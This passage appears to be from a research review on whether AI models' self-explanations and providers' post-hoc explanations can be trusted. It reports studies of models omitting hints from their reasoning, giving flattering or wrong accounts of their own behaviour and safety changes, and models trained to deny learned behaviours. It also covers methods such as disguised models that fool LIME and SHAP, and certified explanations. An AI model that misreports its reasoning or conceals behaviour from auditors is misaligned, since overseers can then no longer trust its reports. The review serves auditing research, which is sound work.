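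Unlike a justification written afterwards, reasoning written before an action can influence it. When a model describes how it tends to behave, the description covers many situations, most of which are not in its context. Even a perfect description of Composer's habit would not have revealed the discard rule that caused it.

### The argument for trusting the account

The case for believing such an account rests on three premises:

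1. The model has access to the cause of its behaviour.
2. It reports what it has access to.
3. Training has not rewarded misreporting.

An accurate account does not show that a model has access to its internal states, since a model that knows how AI assistants usually behave could often guess correctly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore also requires grounding, meaning that the report must causally depend on the internal state it describes. The premise about training matters because nobody can test a model's reports in every situation.

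### Access to the cause of a single decision

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when researchers changed the models' behaviour.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help an outsider. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

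gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that an explanation achieves, so a rise from 70% to 79% would be a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some access to their own real criteria.

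But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Some other apparent successes do not require access to the model's internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well. In another well-known test, researchers steer a model's activations towards a concept and ask the model whether anyone has interfered with them. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, and four open models often reported interference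 there too. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models can access their own internal states for some tasks, but not universally or reliably. It cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which sets how random their word choice is) than at predicting that of other models.

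### Access to a learned disposition

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to make risky choices described its approach to lotteries as "risk-seeking". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated Betley and colleagues' three experiments on open models.

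| What the model learned to do | Example of a question | Answers showing self-awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Is your code vulnerable? | 82% |
| Get a user to say "ring" | Which of these words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Get a user to say "spring" | The same, for "spring" | 68% |

Steering the original model with a single direction produced similar rates. The direction may simply make risk more attractive, which would change both the model's gambles and its answer to "risk or safety?". In that case, the answer would not have to depend on any knowledge of the model's own choices.

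*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes stronger evidence from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes, such as how much price matters relative to location. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and they could not have drawn the weights from general knowledge because the numbers were random.

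Self-descriptions can also follow later changes, though imperfectly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them broadly harmful. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. Across 15 original, damaged and repaired models, self-rated harmfulness correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

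The repair improved the self-ratings more than the behaviour. In the trivia models, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43. The two measures are not directly comparable because the behavioural score used the worst of ten answers. Still, anyone who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought the repair was more complete than it was.

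Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested ordinary dispositions that nobody had specially trained. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, measured separately for many subjects. The models then predicted these rates from either a description of the situation or the exact test questions. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured rates.

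| Source of the prediction | From a description | With the exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than statements about AI in general did. Self-descriptions from newer and larger models were not detectably more accurate. The average behaviour of the other models, which can be measured without asking the model anything, had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own behaviour.

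These findings are compatible with the fine-tuning experiments. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would misbehave. A model could reflect a large shift in its overall character yet be unable to predict which situations will reveal it. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes the basis for a single answer while producing it, but never computes how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations.

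An auditor would most like to hear about unintended changes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each of 213 publicly available fine-tuned models had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories. When asked directly how their own safety had changed, models gave answers that scored worse on average than random guessing.

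### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Hint tests examine the premise that a model reports what it has access to. They work as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. If the model switches to that option, a judge checks whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

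In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and these rates had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 74.8% of cases, an increase Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

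The result depends heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, a language model, found acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer. A keyword search, backed by a panel of three models for unclear cases, found it in 82.6%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the main judge found it in 53.9% of cases and the keyword search in 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while the main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but presents its derivation as independent would pass only the keyword search.

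*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model look at an option more closely and find reasons that determine its answer. But its reasoning would still be incomplete, and an auditor looking for improper influence would want to know about the hint.

Hint tests may also underestimate how informative written reasoning is on harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The review also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

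Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of these omissions may just reflect brevity, since nobody had asked the models about the hint.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that a model's written reasoning affected its answers. They inserted a reason for omitting an obvious item into the reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The item appeared in over 99% of ordinary lists, but in only 7–44% of lists after the insertion, depending on the model and the reason.

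When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the three models often gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. They disclosed the inserted reason in 14.2–70.9% of cases when it was plausible, and in 1.0–17.9% when it was hostile, such as hatred of humans. The models could hardly have guessed the hostile reason, so at least those that disclosed it must have had access to the earlier text.

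The follow-up question apparently went to every sample, including lists that still contained the item. Excluding those lists could raise the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%. It would barely change the rates for hostile reasons, which an auditor most needs to know about.

### What training has rewarded

If training rewards the accounts that people like best, models should describe themselves too favourably, and Blandfort and Pawar found such a bias. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On questions about ability, naming the model raised the prediction. Both effects could come from rewards for flattering self-descriptions or from the text the models learned from.

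Mayne and colleagues found some evidence against concealment that looks deliberate. If training had taught models to hide social bias, their explanations should be misleading most often when a person's sex or race affects the answer. But when models predicted people's income, changing the person's sex or race did not affect the rate of highly misleading explanations. Changing the person's education raised that rate by about 40%, so the models may simply have struggled to describe how they used the most relevant information.

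Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Questioning the model cannot establish whether this has happened, because a model that has learned to give false accounts may also misreport its training. An auditor needs the developer's records of what the training rewarded.

### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers have also tried to train models to explain themselves better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B questions with a hint attached. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy was exactly right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% without this training and 58.1% for a different model with the same training. The model's internals thus seem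 to help it explain its decisions, but ordinary training had not taught it to report what drove them.

A model may give a correct report without using the internal signal that the report is supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that plain training on correct reports can produce such a model. Changing the signal during training, so that the correct report changed with it, fixed the problem.

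In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to learned behaviours. They trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviours. An examiner can attach the adapter to a new copy and ask that copy what it has learned. On 56 models trained to deny their behaviours, an auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. However, a model with the adapter often reports behaviours that it does not have but that appeared in the adapter's training examples.

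Yoshida and colleagues trained similar adapters to detect unintended safety changes. The table shows results from their hardest test, which used new models and new categories of harm. Each score is the average of several accuracy measures, out of 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 14.9 |
| Random guessing | 25.6 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 33.7 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 36.8 |
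| Best adapter | 41.3 |

In another test, which used familiar models but new categories, the classifier did slightly better than the best adapter. So for simple labels, a trained self-report has no clear advantage over reading the activations from outside. The adapter is useful mainly because it can describe a change in words.

Training a model on its own record can also change the behaviour it is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar saw this when they fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured behaviour. The behaviour shifted, so the new descriptions partly fitted the models as they had been before. A detachable adapter avoids this problem because the examiner can remove it after questioning the model. But Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter mainly on copies of the base model it was trained for, and an agent like Composer may drift far from its base over weeks of retraining.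 A developer could check whether the adapter still works by training a known behaviour into a copy of each new version and seeing whether the copy reports it with the adapter attached.

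## Why a provider can choose the explanation that suits it

A company that has to explain its model's decisions may have a reason to mislead, whereas a model that describes itself wrongly may simply lack access to the causes of its behaviour. The company can usually mislead without lying, because the same decision can have several defensible explanations.

Bordt and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on this freedom. They consider complex models that decide about people from a table of features, such as income, age and postcode, and explanations of single decisions. The argument has four steps:

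1. People often need an explanation for legal purposes in an adversarial context, such as a refused loan.
2. Several post-hoc explanations fit the same decision.
3. No fact about the model singles out one of them as the true reason.
4. The provider can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and an examiner cannot show that the choice was wrong.

The legal purpose of explanations is to let people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. All three uses depend on the explanation being true, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve them when the provider has opposing interests.

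They support the second step with experiments on small public datasets. For each person in a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. They also trained two models to predict how diabetes would progress. The models agreed on 94% of patients, but their feature attributions could differ even for those patients. A provider can thus influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, comparison data and model.

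The third step is the most contentious. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated function contains no ranked list of reasons, so every explanation method has to assume what to measure. But some explanations are simply true or false. "You would have received the loan with €10,000 more income" is a claim about the model that can be checked with a single query. Many such statements can be true at once, though, and no fact determines which one the applicant should hear, so a provider can mislead by leaving out the important one.

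An examiner who can query the model can test whether an explanation matches its behaviour. According to Bordt and colleagues, passing such a test shows at most that the explanation is consistent with the decision. It does not show that the explanation gives the reason for the decision, or that the provider withheld nothing.

### One score, two correct attributions

The Shapley value shows how much freedom a provider still has over the explanation after choosing a method honestly. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In machine learning, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between a person's score and the average score.

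Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. Put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time. Feature i's contribution is the resulting change in v, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

φ_i = average over orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)].

A theorem says that this is the only way to divide the total that has certain desirable properties. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and players who contribute equally must receive equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the theorem applies only once somebody has chosen v. Two choices are standard, and they differ in how they fill in the unknown features:

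- The marginal version draws them from the whole population, whatever the known features are.
- The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known features.

Suppose a score equals feature 1 and ignores feature 2, but the two features are always equal in the data. Both average zero, and the person being scored has a value of 1 on each.

| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
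|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when feature 2 alone is known. The marginal version still fills in feature 1 with its average, 0. The conditional version fills it in with 1, because the two features always agree.

The two features can be added in either order. In the marginal version, feature 1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so feature 1 receives 1 and feature 2 receives 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.5.

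If feature 1 is a protected trait such as sex, choosing the conditional version halves its apparent role. If instead feature 2 is the protected trait and feature 1 is a stand-in for it, such as a postcode, the marginal version gives the trait no credit, while the conditional version gives it half. In either case, a provider can choose a standard method that makes the trait look less important.

Researchers have also defended both versions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that crediting an unused feature can help to expose proxies, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same property could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses a trait.

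The gap is usually smaller than in this example because real features rarely match perfectly. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. It also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

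### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could prescribe the method instead. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a basis for this by arguing that the right version depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, which calls for the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the underlying biology than about one model, which calls for the conditional version.

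They tested the first claim on data from a lending website. For each applicant, they replaced the highest-ranked features with average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, since changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change its output, but it shows that asking a precise question can rule out some methods.

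The timing of the choice matters as much as its content. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Among the changes that would have got her the loan are these two:

| Change | Features changed | Distance from her real data |
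|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Choosing the explanation with the fewest changes gives the first one, which reveals that her sex mattered, while choosing the one with the shortest distance gives the second. Both rules are common. A bank that looks at the candidate explanations before announcing its rule can hide the role of sex and still appear to have followed a sound procedure.

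Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the rule the provider actually used, but an auditor sees only the rule the provider states. In their experiments, cherry-picking was very difficult to detect even with full access to the procedure, because it often changed the usual quality measures less than those measures already varied among valid explanations. They therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

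Cryptography can hold a provider to such a procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, the bank sends the customer an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. The customer also supplies part of the random number that the method needs, so the bank cannot try different random samples until it gets an explanation it likes.

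The researchers tested this on small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), using versions of LIME. LIME is a popular method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs for inputs close to one person's data. For the neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

This would stop a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. But the agreed method could still be the wrong one, and the bank would still choose which model to commit to. As the diabetes example shows, two models can make nearly the same decisions and receive different explanations. A provider acting in bad faith could even train a model to look harmless under the agreed method.

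### What deliberate distortion has achieved

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that such models are possible. They started with classifiers that decided purely by race or sex, built disguised versions, and explained those with LIME and with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The table shows how often the protected trait was no longer the most important feature in the explanations.

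| Data | Trait displaced, LIME | Trait displaced, SHAP | Biased decisions preserved, SHAP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Violent crime, 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit risk, 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows how often the disguised model agreed with the original biased one. They always agreed in the LIME tests, but differed on up to a quarter of decisions in the SHAP tests. A more complicated disguise displaced the trait in only 67–71% of cases. Models that fooled LIME failed against SHAP, so the provider had to know which method the examiner would use.

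*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Slack, Hilgard and two colleagues, reported a similar result for small neural networks that predicted crime or credit risk. The manipulated models gave one group a hidden shortcut to a better outcome, so its members needed changes about 2 to 20 times smaller than the explanations suggested. In most tests, the explanations showed both groups needing changes of similar size. All four methods tested search for a counterfactual by improving a candidate step by step. Starting that search from a slightly randomised point reduced the largest advantage from twentyfold to 1.2-fold, although the manipulated model also became less accurate.

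Explanations of learning can be manipulated too. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tested influence functions by picking training images at random and trying to make each one appear the most influential. They succeeded for 64–88% of the images, depending on the dataset, with accuracy falling by at most three percentage points. If the retailer could do this with its hiring program, it could direct a rejected applicant to the wrong training records.

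The evidence on influence scores comes only from logistic regression, a simple type of model, trained on features from an existing image network. The researchers also proved that some datasets contain examples that cannot reach the top of the influence ranking under any such model. As defences, they suggest a cryptographic proof of honest training and a check that training reached a minimum of the loss, as influence functions assume.

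These experiments show what a determined provider could do with small models, not what companies are doing. Choosing a convenient standard method takes less effort than disguising a model and is harder to challenge. Bordt and colleagues note that a code review could in principle uncover some explicit attacks, but an examiner would struggle to argue that one reasonable setting was illegitimate.

The experiments also point to a risk in prescribing a method, because a dishonest provider can target a published method. An auditor could reduce this risk by prescribing one method for disclosure and checking the model with other, unannounced methods.

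### Giving the auditor the model

An auditor with access to the model can check directly for manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a quality score called AXE. In a repeat of the attack on LIME and SHAP, AXE always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the attack was already known, and a provider who knows how AXE works could adapt to it.

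The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, it is NP-hard to detect explanations that hide discrimination. No known algorithm can do this efficiently in every case, though detection may still be feasible in many practical cases.

Bordt and colleagues agree that an auditor with access to everything, including source code and training data, could rule out crude tampering, retrain the model and compute her own explanations. But if several explanations were defensible, she still could not prove that the provider's was the correct one. They argue that at that point she should ignore the provider's explanations and examine the system itself.

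### Testing the decisions directly

This advice is sound for detecting discrimination. An auditor of the retailer's hiring program can change an applicant's recorded sex, keep everything else the same and see whether the ranking changes. The result doesn't depend on which Shapley version the provider chooses. If the program uses a stand-in for sex instead, this test will find nothing, so the auditor should also compare outcomes for real male and female applicants.

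An auditor needs to control the test data herself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that small changes can make a dataset that fails a fairness criterion appear to meet it, and that statistical tests for tampering can fail to detect the changes. In *The Unseen Hand* (2026), an attack reduced the SHAP value of a protected trait to effectively zero while bringing standard fairness measures close to their ideal values. The SHAP result is for a simple model on one diabetes dataset, but it means an explanation and a fairness report that both show no bias do not necessarily confirm each other.

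A provider may also recognise the audit and behave better while it lasts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors compare a platform's answers with what they already know about the task. For example, if an auditor knows from other sources which applicants are clearly qualified, a provider whose program rejects many of them to balance its figures will look suspicious.

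Direct tests are more useful for answering the auditor's questions than the applicant's. If an auditor finds that the program treats men and women alike, a rejected woman still doesn't know why it rejected her or what she could change. She needs an explanation, but it could consist of tested claims, ideally including the results for the features she asks about.

### Models that people can read

Another response is to avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a points system. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. Slack and colleagues, in their paper on LIME and SHAP, summarise her argument that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model and present correlations instead of its original computation. With a readable model, the applicant can see the computation itself.

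In the Shapley example, the entire model is "score = feature 1". Someone who reads that line doesn't need a method for dividing the credit, so the provider has none to choose. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism does not apply to such models, although in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

If several readable models are about equally accurate, the provider can still choose the one whose reasons look best. Readers also need the data to see that feature 1 always matches a protected trait, because the formula does not show it. Finally, the public needs assurance that the published model is the one in use, which a cryptographic commitment could provide.

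The main drawback of readable models is weaker performance, and the size of the loss varies by task. For credit or hiring decisions based on a few dozen features, a regulator could reasonably require a provider to show that a readable model is not good enough before allowing an opaque one. For an agent like Composer, no readable substitute exists. A supposedly simple model also has to be readable in practice, since a decision tree can grow too deep for anyone to follow, as the Atari experiments showed.

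### When the system has learned since the decision

When a model keeps learning, the provider can also choose which version to explain. Suppose the model rejected an applicant in June using the rule "score = feature 1", where feature 1 is the protected trait. By September, when she challenges the decision, retraining has changed the rule to "score = feature 2". The two features are always equal, so every applicant would still get the same score. But the marginal Shapley values for features 1 and 2 have switched from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. An explanation computed from the September version would correctly describe that version and give the trait no role, although the June decision depended only on the trait.

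This can happen without anyone intending it, because when two features carry the same information, training can shift weight from one to the other for no important reason. Testing the September version by changing the applicant's recorded trait would also show no effect.

The comparison data can change the explanation even if the model and the applicant stay the same. For a linear score, Chen and colleagues give the marginal Shapley value as the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. In June, feature 1 had a weight of 1 and an average of 0, so the applicant's value of 1 received a credit of 1. If the average among recent applicants has since risen to 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.2, and the feature appears to matter one-fifth as much.

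Fixing the explanation method in advance is therefore not enough for a system that learns. The provider must also preserve the model version that made the decision, the comparison data, the settings and any random numbers before it knows who will complain. With a scheme like ExpProof, it would have to publish a new commitment for every version and link each decision to the commitment for the version that made it. An auditor could then test that version even after the model has changed.

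A preserved model can be used to check whether the June decision was lawful, but it may give poor advice about the next application. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected borrower that she needs a higher income and two more years of work, and accepts her once she has both. If the bank had retrained its model in the meantime, that advice might no longer have held. Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another, even though both had made the same decision. Those were different types of model, so successive versions of one model may agree more often. Still, an applicant contesting a decision needs an explanation of the old version, while one reapplying needs an explanation of the current version and some indication of how long that explanation will remain valid.

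## Explanations that come with a guarantee

A small alteration to the input or the training data can also change an explanation. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a result cannot change by more than a stated amount under stated conditions. For example, a certificate for an explanation might guarantee that at least 80 of the 100 most important pixels in an image will remain in the top 100 if someone alters the image by at most a given distance. The guarantee covers only the alterations specified in its threat model, not larger changes or changes of another kind.

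Such a certificate guarantees that an explanation is stable, but a stable explanation can still be false. Suppose the vendor of the hiring program told every applicant, "Your work experience decided the outcome." This explanation would be perfectly stable because nothing an applicant submitted could change it, but it would be useless and possibly false in every case.

### Smoothed saliency maps

Tiny changes to an image can redraw its saliency map while the classification stays the same. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, limit this by averaging:

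1. Add random noise to the image many times and compute a saliency map for each noisy copy.
2. In each map, set the most salient pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Average the maps.

Two nearby images have similar noisy copies, so their averages are similar too. Let ρ be the largest distance that an attacker may move the image, σ the standard deviation of the noise, Φ the cumulative normal distribution and h₍ᵢ₎ the i-th largest value in the averaged map. At least i of the top K pixels must stay in the top K if

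Φ(Φ⁻¹(h₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎.

Suppose K is 100, 2ρ/σ is 0.5 and the 80th pixel has a value of 0.90. The left side is then 0.78. If the 120th pixel has a value of 0.78 or less, at least 80 of the top 100 pixels will stay. For fewer to stay, at least 21 new pixels would have to enter the top 100. At least one of them would have to come from below rank 120 and overtake a pixel from the original top 80, which the inequality rules out.

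The average comes from a finite sample. With 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone requires a gap of 0.79 between the two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduced the required gap to about 0.06. Even then, the certificates guaranteed nothing without step 2.

The distances are also small. One ImageNet test used ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change one colour value by 3% of its range, or all 150,528 values by less than 0.01% each.

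Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels as important or unimportant, and abstain on the rest. They tested 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers, and two gradient methods came close to the constant explanation in practice. At the last layer of convolutional networks, these two methods produced almost constant grid patterns, which had some of the highest certification rates. But when the researchers tiled four images together, the maps located the right image no better than chance.

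Deleting the pixels these maps marked as important still made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. Anani and colleagues suspect it fell simply because removing a grid of pixels damages the image. A useless map can therefore be certified as stable and also pass a common test of faithfulness.

### Certified data attribution

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, ask how far a training example's influence score could move if the training data were slightly different. Their robust influence interval runs from the lowest to the highest score the example could receive:

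[min I(D′), max I(D′)] over all datasets D′ with W(D′, D) ≤ ε.

D is the actual dataset and I(D′) is the score after training on D′. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move the examples to turn one dataset into the other. For models with a single best solution, such as logistic regression, the interval is approximately I(D) ± εL, where L is the fastest rate at which moving the data can change the score. If two examples' intervals do not overlap, their ranking is certified.

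Influence functions are unreliable for deep networks, so there the researchers used TRAK, a method that treats the trained network as approximately linear:

score = φ(test)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z).

φ(z) is a list of gradients used as the features of example z, and C is the covariance matrix of these features across the training data.

Ordinary distance fails because the score uses the inverse of C. If one feature has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.0001, the score multiplies the second feature's contribution by 10,000, so a change that is tiny in ordinary distance can change the ranking. In the network that Li and colleagues tested, the largest variance was about 271,000 times the smallest. L was about 77 million, the intervals were so wide that they all overlapped, and the method certified 0% of ranking pairs.

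They then rescaled distance by the covariance:

distance(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(z) − φ(z′))].

In the two-feature example, a shift of 0.01 in the second feature now counts as much as a shift of 1 in the first, because each equals one standard deviation. L fell to about 1 million, and the method certified 68.7% of pairs.

The new distance assigns large values to the changes that disturb the ranking most, which excludes many of them from the threat model. The scores did not become more stable. The 0% and the 68.7% therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, and an outsider who tampers with the data has no reason to choose only changes that are small under the new distance.

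The certificate also covers only very small changes. Its formula for L uses self-influence, SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z), which is the squared length of an example under the new distance:

L = 2 √SI(test) √SI(z) R,

where R is the length of the longest training example. It follows that for ordinary test images no two intervals can be disjoint once ε reaches 1/(2R). The reported L implies that R is at least 71, so ε must be below about 0.007. Across 50,000 images, this allows a total movement of about 350, the equivalent of moving five images by 71 each. An outsider who replaced a handful of images with very different ones could exceed that. Even within this range the interval is only approximate, because the calculation leaves out terms of order ε².

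Self-influence may be more useful in practice than the certificate. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and ranked all the images by self-influence. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.970, meaning that a random mislabelled image scored higher than a random correctly labelled one 97% of the time. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the mislabelled images, but slightly more than half of the images in it were correctly labelled. The test did not include poisoned examples designed to look ordinary. A rare but genuine success in an agent's log might also score high, so a high score is a reason to inspect a record but does not by itself justify deleting it.

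All of these results concern an image classifier trained on a fixed dataset, and the researchers trained only its final layer, which has 5,130 weights. Training an agent would add another source of change, because altering one experience also alters the data the agent gathers next.

Certifying the interventional counterfactual would also require a limit on how far a changed policy can shift its own future data. That limit would have to hold in every round, and the shifts could compound. If each round could enlarge a shift by 10%, fifty rounds could enlarge it about 117-fold. Li and colleagues' interval includes no term for these shifts.

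### Feature sets that provably suffice

Other guarantees concern whether an explanation is true. A set of features S is sufficient for a decision if keeping those features at their actual values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features do within an allowed range:

for every allowed x′ that matches x on S, decision(x′) = decision(x).

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it is as uninformative as the constant explanation. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient set, from which no feature can be dropped. The usual search lets one more feature vary at each step and runs a verifier, a program that looks for either a proof that the decision cannot change or a counterexample.

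*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates the search on a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The first five measurements could all vary by up to 0.6 without changing the result. When the sixth varied too, the verifier found a counterexample, so the sixth belongs in the explanation. The verifier ran out of time on the seventh and ninth. The standard method also adds these two to the explanation, although they may be irrelevant.

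Their alternative labels such features "unknown" and keeps searching. When a network with about 230,000 activation units was given an image of a handwritten digit, the standard explanation covered much of the image. The new one picked out a small group of pixels where the verifier had found a change that altered the network's answer.

Each query can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest possible sufficient set is believed to be even harder, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using cautious bounds on the network's output to free many features at once. The method handled a ResNet, a standard type of image network, on small colour photographs. Its sets are sufficient but may contain more features than necessary.

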